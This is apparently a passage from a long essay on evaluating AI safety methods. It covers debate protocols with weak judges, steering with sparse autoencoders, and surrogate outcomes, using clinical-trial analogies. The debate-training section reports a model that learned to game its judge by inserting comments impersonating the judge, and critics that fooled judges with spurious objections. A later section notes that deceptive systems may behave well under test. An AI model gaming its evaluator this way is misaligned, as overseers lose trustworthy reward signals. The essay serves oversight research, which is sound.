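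On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on which model was judging. Debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than they were alone, made GPT-3.5 more accurate (P = 0.037), and had no significant effect on Gemini Pro 1.0. A team with access to only one of these judges could have reported that debate helps, harms or makes no difference, using the same questions and debaters.

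Kenton and colleagues suggested that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was a poor test because the debaters were copies of the judge. Both explanations are plausible, but they offered them after seeing the results. The one gain would also not be statistically significant at the stricter 1.25% threshold that the Bonferroni correction sets for four comparisons.

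### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) looked more directly at why debate helps some judges and not others. It used a version of debate in which one AI proposes an answer and a second AI, the critic, can agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge sees the problem and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the consultant does not have to defend answers it would not have chosen.

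The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
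| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The gain in the first row shrinks to 7.3 points with simpler instructions to the judge, but remains significant.

The researchers calculated that the two failed tests had 80% power to detect gains of about 3.3 points in the gpt-oss pair and 4.6 points in the smaller Qwen pair. Debate had little or no effect with those models, so neither result looks like a false negative of the kind that could have ended the development of levomilnacipran. But anyone who concluded from either result that debate doesn't work in general would have been wrong about the other three pairs.

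Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the two pairs that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time under debate. The three judges that benefited from debate worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time.

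The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and the researchers' forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes this as a capability threshold for the judge. The code results fit this description. The two judges that gained nothing could solve 52% and 59% of the problems by themselves, while the one that gained could solve 65%. But the logic judges benefited even though they could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles, so no single solve rate can be the threshold for every task. Both failures came from code and two of the three successes from logic, so it is hard to separate the effect of the models from that of the task. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their explanation as a hypothesis based on five pairs.

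A judge can also be strong enough that debate adds little. Elasky and colleagues gave the saved transcripts from the first pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, and debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate's score barely changed (0.833 with the old judge and 0.837 with the new one).

A change of judge can reverse the ranking of two safety methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement step by step. The newer protocol did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones.

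### Human judges and AI judges

If debate needs a judge that checks arguments carefully, people may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested both as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose which claim they believed before the debate and again after it.

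People's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a significant increase (P = 0.028). In a separate group that saw a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than it appears. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and by the standard test for comparing two proportions, the gap could easily be due to chance (P of about 0.25). The debate group also started below the 50% it would have scored by guessing, so part of its improvement may have been a return to that level.

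Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges on the same claims. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the other six did not change significantly. Several models started above 84%, probably because they had already learned the facts in training, so debate could add little. In other runs, the researchers instructed the judges to hold a particular view, which was false half the time. Starting accuracy dropped to around 50%, and debate then improved two judges significantly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten points. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping about AI judges, though the gains were not consistent.

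The high starting scores are a problem for retesting in general. A question that was hard for one model generation may be in the training data of the next, so researchers who repeat an old test on new models may learn only that the models now know the answers. Human judges change far more slowly, so results about how well people judge debates may last longer than results about AI judges, at least until debaters become much more persuasive.

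### Training models through debate

Most of these experiments asked trained models to debate, but Irving and his co-authors had proposed debate as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this use on mathematics problems. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task well.

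In their setup, Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model learns both roles, while the judge stays the same. In the baseline, Alice trains without Bob. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

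Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, even as the judge's scores continued to climb. Alice had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed close to its peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

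(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. On tasks without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they cannot stop training at the peak.

The baseline is an example of a positive result that does not last. Early in training, accuracy and reward both rose, and a team could reasonably have concluded that the judge worked. Accuracy later began to fall because Alice had become better at exploiting the mistakes of an unchanged judge.

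Training can also reveal benefits that tests on finished models miss. Elasky and colleagues found that more rounds of rebuttal made no difference to the judge's verdicts. In the training experiment, letting Alice reply to Bob also made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped considerably when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words.

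The success depended on a restriction that may not suit other models. In early runs, Bob learned to win by overwhelming the judge with long critiques, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, say they saw Bob's advantage "at least with our current judge model". A stronger judge might not need the limit, and a stronger critic might learn to mislead the judge in 50 words.

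Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that Alice's accuracy improved but Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A key difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that Wells's model could already solve most of its easier problems before training. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

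### How much do better models explain?

The studies differ in much more than the strength of their models.

| Year | Study | Who argued | Who judged | Text hidden from the judge? | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues (two studies) | People | People | No, but time was limited | No gain |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | People | Yes | Gain with human debaters only |
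| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | AI | People and AI | Yes | Gain |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | AI | AI | On some tasks | Clear gain mainly where text was hidden |
| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | AI | AI | No | Gain in three of five pairs |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | AI | People and AI | No text to hide | Gain for people, mixed for AI |

Weak AI models cannot explain the failures in 2022, because people wrote all the arguments. The writing wasn't poor either, since the sample of arguments that researchers graded in the two-turn study averaged above 7 out of 10. The clearest change between 2022 and 2023 was that the judges could no longer see the story. The 2022 results may be correct for the situation tested, where the reader already has the text and the best quotations from it, and arguments add little.

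To show that the 2022 results were false negatives, someone would have to rerun those experiments with the same stories and time limits and find a benefit. To find out whether better models make a difference, they could have a current model write the arguments and keep everything else the same. None of the later studies in the table did either.

Experiments that change one model at a time are better evidence. When Kenton and colleagues varied the judge, the effect of debate went from harmful to helpful and back. When they varied the debaters, stronger ones led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, mainly on tasks with a hidden text. In the Qwen experiment, a stronger judge reduced the benefit by about three quarters. Better models can therefore increase or reduce the benefit, because a better critic can help the judge more but a better judge needs less help.

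### Results that expire

A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, suggests that oversight will also become harder. The researchers measured how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate. At a given gap in skill, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. A method that works today may therefore fail on a model that is much further ahead of its judge.

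Some results may last longer if the gap in skill between the judge and the model it supervises matters more than their absolute skill. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation. Each judge would then be about one generation behind the model it supervises, and an experiment with that gap might remain informative after both models are retired. This reasoning would not apply to people who supervise AI directly, because they do not improve with each generation of models.

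A simple calculation shows how quickly old results could lose their value. Suppose that each new model generation has a chance s of changing things so much that the old result is no longer a guide, in which case belief in the method returns to its starting level, p. After k generations, the chance that the method works on the current models is

p + (chance after the test − p) × (1 − s)ᵏ

The table uses the first section's figures, including a starting chance of 25%, and sets s at 30% for illustration.

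| Model generations since the test | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 35.0% |

After three generations, the chance that a failed method works is most of the way back to what it was before the test. Immediately after the failure, a second test was worth running only if a working method would be worth about 19 times the cost of the test. Now about 7 times is enough. But the chance that a successful method still works has fallen below 50%, so a team that retests failed methods for this reason should be just as willing to retest successful ones.

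The value of s is unknown, and it must vary between methods. A technique that depends on the details of one model's internal activity may become outdated sooner than one that only needs the model's answers. The formula also treats each change as random, although researchers may know something about its direction. If debate failed because the critic was no better than the judge, researchers have a specific reason to try again when a new critic is clearly better than the judge, but not when only the judge has improved.

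Researchers can check whether a result is likely to hold for new models before they repeat the whole experiment. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge on the intended task and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The checks resemble testing a tumour for an EGFR mutation before prescribing gefitinib. They will be less reliable than the mutation test until researchers confirm the two conditions on many more pairs of models.

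### Models that researchers can no longer run

A researcher who doubts an old drug trial can usually obtain the same compound and test it again. Gemtuzumab, for example, came back as the same antibody at a different dose. But many AI models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers do not release the weights, the numbers that define the model. Once a company replaces such a model and switches it off, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used it.

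Three of the four judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues were models of this kind. The team included Gemma 7B, whose weights are public, partly to make the work easier to reproduce. But Gemma 7B was the judge they thought too weak to benefit from debate, so the easiest part of the experiment to repeat is also the least informative about how debate helps.

If a later team gets a different result with a new model, it may not be able to tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new model behaves differently. Running both models side by side would help settle the question, but only if the old one still exists.

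Saved transcripts are a partial substitute for the original models. Elasky and colleagues published their prompts and the outputs from each round so that others could rebuild the paper's tables and figures. Anyone can give those debates to a new judge, as the researchers did with Qwen3.5-122B. But the transcripts can't show how the original debaters would have answered a new question or behaved after further training. Teams that expect to need an exact repeat should include at least one capable model with public weights and keep a copy.

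### Moving targets in medicine

Medical results can also stop holding. Penicillin once killed most strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, but most strains now resist it, partly because the drug killed the susceptible ones. Tumours that respond to gefitinib also usually become resistant in time. Resistance is the closest medical parallel to reward hacking, because in both cases the treatment favours whatever can evade it. Resistance may take years to spread through a bacterial population, whereas Alice learned to evade the judge within a single training run.

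Changes in standard care can also make a drug less useful. For decades, doctors gave beta-blockers to heart attack patients based on trials mostly run before stents and statins were common. Patients not taking beta-blockers now do much better than such patients did then, and recent trials disagree about whether the drugs still help people whose hearts pump normally. The stronger Qwen judge similarly made debate less useful, because the alternative improved while debate's accuracy stayed the same.

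These changes usually leave time for a trial to finish and for doctors to use its results. A phase 3 programme takes about three years, and the disease and its standard treatment may change only slightly in that time. By contrast, new frontier models kept appearing while the novice biology trial was under way. A team that evaluates a safety method should therefore decide in advance which changes in the models would call for a retest. Similarly, hospitals regularly test bacteria from their patients for antibiotic resistance and change what they prescribe when a drug stops working, without concluding that the original trials were wrong.

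## Was the method tested at its best?

A team can also get a misleading result from current models if it sets the method up badly. Elicitation means setting up a model or method so that a test shows what it can do. For a safety method, this means choosing which layer of the model to work on, which features to use, how to word the prompts, what data to train on and how strongly to intervene. Any of these choices can decide the result, as the dose did for gemtuzumab ozogamicin. The judge's instructions partly decided the result for debate.

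Several teams, for example, have tested steering with SAEs on the same benchmark with different setups, and the best scores were about three times the original ones.

### How steering works

When an SAE rebuilds an activation, each active feature contributes its own direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. To steer a model, researchers pick a feature and add its direction to the activation at one layer while the model is writing:

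h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the feature's direction and α is the strength. If the feature represents baseball, the model should start writing about baseball. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. Safety researchers hope to use steering to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably or to reduce its biases.

Steering Gemma 2 9B with a single SAE feature requires choosing a layer, a feature and a strength. With 42 layers, 16,384 features at each layer and 14 strengths to try, there are about 9.6 million possible settings.

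### A benchmark where prompting won

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other ways of detecting concepts in a model or steering it towards them. It used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from a public list of labels that language models had written for SAE features. For each concept, another model generated 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept.

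In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

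score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model write incoherently about baseball.

| Method | Detecting concepts (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
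| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA finetunes a model with little compute by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction per concept from the training examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

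The two SAE rows show how much the choice of feature can matter. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best detector. So the SAEs did contain good detectors, but choosing features by their labels often missed them. However, a direction that identifies a concept may do little to make the model write about it. The better detectors were no better at steering, and the linear probe, which was nearly the best detector, steered even worse than the SAEs.

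Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results were at least partly due to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. They also tried another common way of steering with SAEs, fixing a feature at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, but it scored only 0.088.

Like the SAEs, ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single direction at the same layers, but it scored more than three times as high. The layers and the type of intervention therefore can't be the main reason the SAEs scored so low. Either the SAEs lacked good steering directions for these concepts, or the researchers had not picked the right ones.

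### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the researchers had picked the wrong ones. The usual labels show what a feature responds to, but for steering it matters more what the feature makes the model write. Their test of this has three steps:

1. Pass the feature's direction through the model's final layer to find the 20 tokens it promotes most.
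2. Give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and amplify the feature strongly.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest as the next token, and note its rank and probability.

The output score is the increase that steering causes in this quantity:

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the model writes the token next. One feature that promotes the word "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another feature responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Features that respond to particular words were most common in the first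 half of the model's layers, features that affect the output were most common in the last third, and few features did both.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using only features with a high enough output score. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
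| ReFT-r1, original test | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeat test, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeat test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues' SAE scores are about three times the original ones, and reach 91% of LoRA's score at layer 20 and 81% at layer 31. They concluded that better feature selection closes most of the gap. That is true of the gap to LoRA, but prompting still scored about twice as high as the SAEs.

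At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain did not come from selecting features, because the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any were selected. Arad and colleagues suggested that their sample of instructions or the instability of AI judges might explain that early rise. They had also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A difference in the arithmetic may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues describe computing the harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers before combining the three averages. Suppose all five answers get full marks for fluency and relevance, but only one contains the concept and gets full marks for it. The first procedure gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.86. The second can never give a lower score than the first, and the comparison did not use it for the LoRA and prompting scores.

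The fairest measure of the selection procedure is therefore the comparison within the repeat test, where the procedure raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Even these figures overstate its benefit, because it discards any concept whose feature has a low output score instead of looking for a better feature. Comparing the score on the remaining concepts with LoRA's average over all concepts is a bit like comparing gefitinib's response rate in patients with the EGFR mutation with another drug's response rate in all patients.

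The DeepMind team had counted the original steering result among its reasons for moving away from SAEs. The newer scores make that result less damning but don't reverse it. The team was asking whether SAEs could beat simpler tools, and the newer scores don't show them beating prompting, the simplest of those tools.

### Was the problem the features or their labels?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also thought the benchmark had been unfair to SAEs, but they blamed the labels more than the features. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature was active mostly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tested each at 20 strengths.

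With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had developed their procedure on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, so they also tested it on layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. This makes it less likely that they had just adjusted the procedure until it worked on one layer.

Their procedure also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. Both rebuttals therefore agree that the benchmark underrated SAEs but disagree about why. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the results differ because they tuned the strength for each feature while the benchmark used one strength for all. They seem to be mistaken about the benchmark, since Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept.

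The comparison with LoRA has a weakness here too, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used the original labels. Prompting also did better with the new labels, probably because they were simpler for the model to understand, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

### The smallest strength that works

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a dose-finding study for steering. For each feature, they tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and looked for the smallest one that raised a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

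At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 23 of 100 features reached the threshold at a strength of 2, another 39 at 3, another 25 at 5 and one more at 10. The other 12 never reached it. A team that tested every feature only at a strength of 2 would have rejected 77 of them, although 65 of those worked at a higher strength.

The same range of strengths worked poorly at other layers. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold, and Khan and colleagues think most of them needed a stronger push than any they tried. At layer 24 of the smaller model, the same nominal strengths had about 2.5 times as much force as two layers earlier, and the model's writing became incoherent.

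Khan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the required strength without running the model. In the Gemma models, features whose directions were close to those of many other features tended to need less strength. Outside the layer where the writing collapsed, the correlations were between −0.29 and −0.55, which was enough to rank features roughly but not to predict the strength each one needed. The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, this crowding only helped to predict whether a feature would work at all, and crowded features were more likely to fail.

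The study did not measure side effects, so in medical terms it estimated a minimum effective dose but not a maximum tolerated one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), a separate study, did measure them, and used easily computed statistics about each feature to predict how cleanly that feature would steer. Screening features this way helped on new texts, but what worked varied from model to model.

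Other researchers steer with many features at once, usually the 100 or more that differ most between good and bad examples of a behaviour. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets beat the standard top 100, although a few might have done so by luck. They then designed a selection method that adds features similar to the top-ranked ones. This method raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5.

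Even sensible criteria for selecting features can disagree almost completely. For every task in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), an average of at most 3% of the features chosen by one criterion were also chosen by another.

### Why drug developers have less to search

A drug developer usually has to choose among a few doses and schedules, and it has two chances, in phases 1 and 2, to rule out the wrong ones before paying for a large trial.

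A safety method often has no earlier phase of testing, so the evaluation used to decide its future may also be the first time anyone has tried it on the model in question. Some teams do extra work after a bad result, as the DeepMind team did when it retrained its sparse autoencoders on chat data, but each team decides how much to do.

AI research has an advantage over clinical trials because searching for a method's best settings takes little time and compute. Wu and colleagues could find the best strength for each concept separately, which is like finding the best dose for every patient in a trial. They tested 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each of 500 concepts at four layers, which took about 280,000 answers per steering method. Arad and colleagues' output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so a team could score all 16,384 features at one layer in a little over a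 day.

### Can bad setup excuse any failure?

With millions of possible settings, some will always be untried. If supporters of a method blame the setup after every failure, no result will ever count against the method.

The earlier blind-test calculation, with the same figures, shows roughly how much this excuse should count. If there is a 5% chance that the setup would make even a working method fail, a negative result lowers the method's chance of working from 25% to 7.7%. If there is a 60% chance of such a setup, the same result lowers the method's chance of working to 18.8%. So even a setup that was probably bad doesn't fully excuse the failure. Before they see the result, supporters should also say how likely they think a bad setup is, because afterwards they may be tempted to settle on 60%.

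An excuse for a failure is worth taking seriously if it names a specific fault and someone tests whether fixing it helps. Arad and colleagues did this when they blamed the failure of SAEs on the choice of features and tried choosing them differently. Their explanation was partly right. A supporter who said only that SAEs needed more tuning would have left nothing specific to check.

A team can prevent much of the argument over whether a method was tested at its best by fixing a tuning budget in advance, for example 200 configurations or two weeks of work. If the method fails, the team can report that it failed with that much tuning. Someone else might still make it work with ten times as much, but a method that needs months of tuning for every new model would be of limited use to a developer.

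The baseline should get the same tuning budget as the method being tested. If a team reports the best of 14 noisy scores for one method and a single score for an equally good one, the first will look about 1.7 standard errors better on average. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, and they avoided this bias by choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another. Prompting had no strength to tune and still won, so the SAEs probably did not lose because they were tuned less.

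Equal tuning budgets do not make the comparison even, though. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage over steering that no tuning budget can match. That is a good reason to keep studying steering after it loses, but someone who needs to control a model today has no reason to ignore prompting's advantage.

Teams should also make sure that one method doesn't outperform the others just because it intervenes more forcefully. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods at settings where each changes the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

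### Positive controls

A positive control is a case in which a working test should give a positive result, like sertraline in the St John's wort trial. Prompting and ReFT-r1 were the positive controls in the steering benchmark, and their high scores show that the judge could recognise successful steering. But the scores don't show that the researchers had set up the SAEs properly, just as a good result for sertraline would not have shown that the dose of St John's wort was right.

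A team can check its test setup by planting an effect that the method ought to find. Sheshadri and colleagues came close to this in their auditing study by planting the hidden behaviours themselves. But they did not know whether the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had features for those behaviours, so they could not tell from the SAE tool's poor result which part of the setup was at fault.

To test steering with a planted effect, a team could take a direction that already steers well, such as one ReFT-r1 has learned for baseball, and hide it among the SAE's 16,384 features. It would then run its usual procedure for choosing a feature and a strength. If the procedure missed the planted direction, the team would know that its selection was at fault and the SAE had not had a fair test. If the procedure found the planted direction but no ordinary feature that steered nearly as well, the SAE itself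 would be the more likely problem.

Negative controls also help, because a flexible search can find patterns in noise. Arad and colleagues checked that discarding the same number of features at random did not improve steering. Khan and colleagues fixed their 10-point threshold in advance, then shuffled their data 1,000 times to see how strong a correlation chance could produce. In the Gemma layers they analysed, 95% of the shuffled correlations were weaker than about 0.17 to 0.23, while the real ones reached 0.55.

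## Do the outcome measures track safety?

Even if a team sets up a method well, it can score the method only on something it can measure, such as the share of harmful prompts a detector catches. This is a proxy outcome, which stands in for the outcome that matters. If the proxy doesn't track safety, a careful test will measure the proxy precisely but won't show whether the method improves safety.

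### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

In medicine, proxy outcomes are called surrogate endpoints. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival, which makes it shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how surrogate endpoints are defined.

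The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate outcome can mislead. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. CAST randomised 1,498 patients only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate outcome before the comparison began.

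After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also stopped early because more patients died on it, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

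CAST measured deaths directly, but readers could still apply its result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied.

### How medicine checks a surrogate

Extra heartbeats did predict death, so a correlation between a surrogate and the real outcome is not enough. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two questions. One is whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the final outcome. The other is whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. Answering the latter takes a collection of randomised trials that measured both. In its simplest form, the analysis fits a line through the trials:

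effect on final outcome = a + b × (effect on surrogate) + error

The R² of this line is the share of the variation in final effects that the surrogate effects explain. If R² is close to 1, a new trial's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome well.

| Cancer and surrogate | Final outcome | Trials (patients) | R² between trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: no tumour left after drug treatment before surgery | Survival without relapse or similar event | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
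| HER2-positive breast: survival without disease | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal, earlier trials: time without progression | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal, later analysis: time without progression | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, breast cancer patients whose tumours disappeared before surgery had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet how much a treatment raised the rate of disappearance barely predicted how much it would prevent relapses. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation whatever the treatment does. A treatment can also affect survival in other ways, for instance through lethal side effects. And doctors who see that a tumour has not disappeared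 may give stronger treatment afterwards, which reduces the difference in survival.

The colorectal rows show that a validated surrogate can stop being valid. Time without progression predicted survival well while patients had few options after their first treatment failed, and less well once better drugs were available. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a surrogate validated on old drugs may fail for one that works by a new mechanism.

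Most surrogates in cancer research fail this kind of check. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) describes a systematic review in which most validation studies found little correlation between the surrogate and survival.

### Why safety methods have little to validate against

To validate a proxy for safety methods in the same way, researchers would need to know how a dozen or so methods each affected both the proxy and the real outcome. They can easily measure the effects on the proxy, but the real outcome may be whether a future system, much more capable than today's, deceives the people supervising it. Nobody can observe that before the system exists, and letting it cause harm to collect data would defeat the purpose of the safety method. Scanning a tumour also doesn't make it shrink, but a deceptive system might behave well whenever it recognised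 a test.

This difficulty does not apply to every safety problem. Developers can compare a jailbreak benchmark with the jailbreaks people use on a released chatbot, and a test for reward hacking with what happens in later training runs. The difficulty is greatest for the harms that most worry safety researchers, because those have fewer real cases to learn from, or none.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate, which agencies use when deciding which treatments a health system should pay for. The lowest is a plausible biological explanation, the next is a correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome across patients, and the highest is a correlation between treatment effects on the two across trials. By this standard, most proxies used to evaluate safety methods have only a plausible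 explanation behind them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarks are often proxies of proxies. For example, designers might turn "honesty" into a set of questions and then turn the model's answers into a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks in that review explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, external regulations, or social standards.

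### An audit of the scores for sparse autoencoders

Without a real outcome to compare against, researchers can still check whether a proxy behaves as any sensible measure should. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did this for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAE designs.

Chanin audited six of the tests. Two of them, sparse probing and a newer version called sae-probes, measure how well a few SAE features can detect a concept. Sae-probes uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, while the older version uses five. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) grew out of Marks and colleagues' work on stopping a profession classifier from relying on gender. It deletes the features linked to an unwanted concept and measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most for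 one class, such as one profession, and checks that detectors for other classes still work. The remaining tests check whether a language model can describe a feature accurately, and whether editing features changes one fact without changing others.

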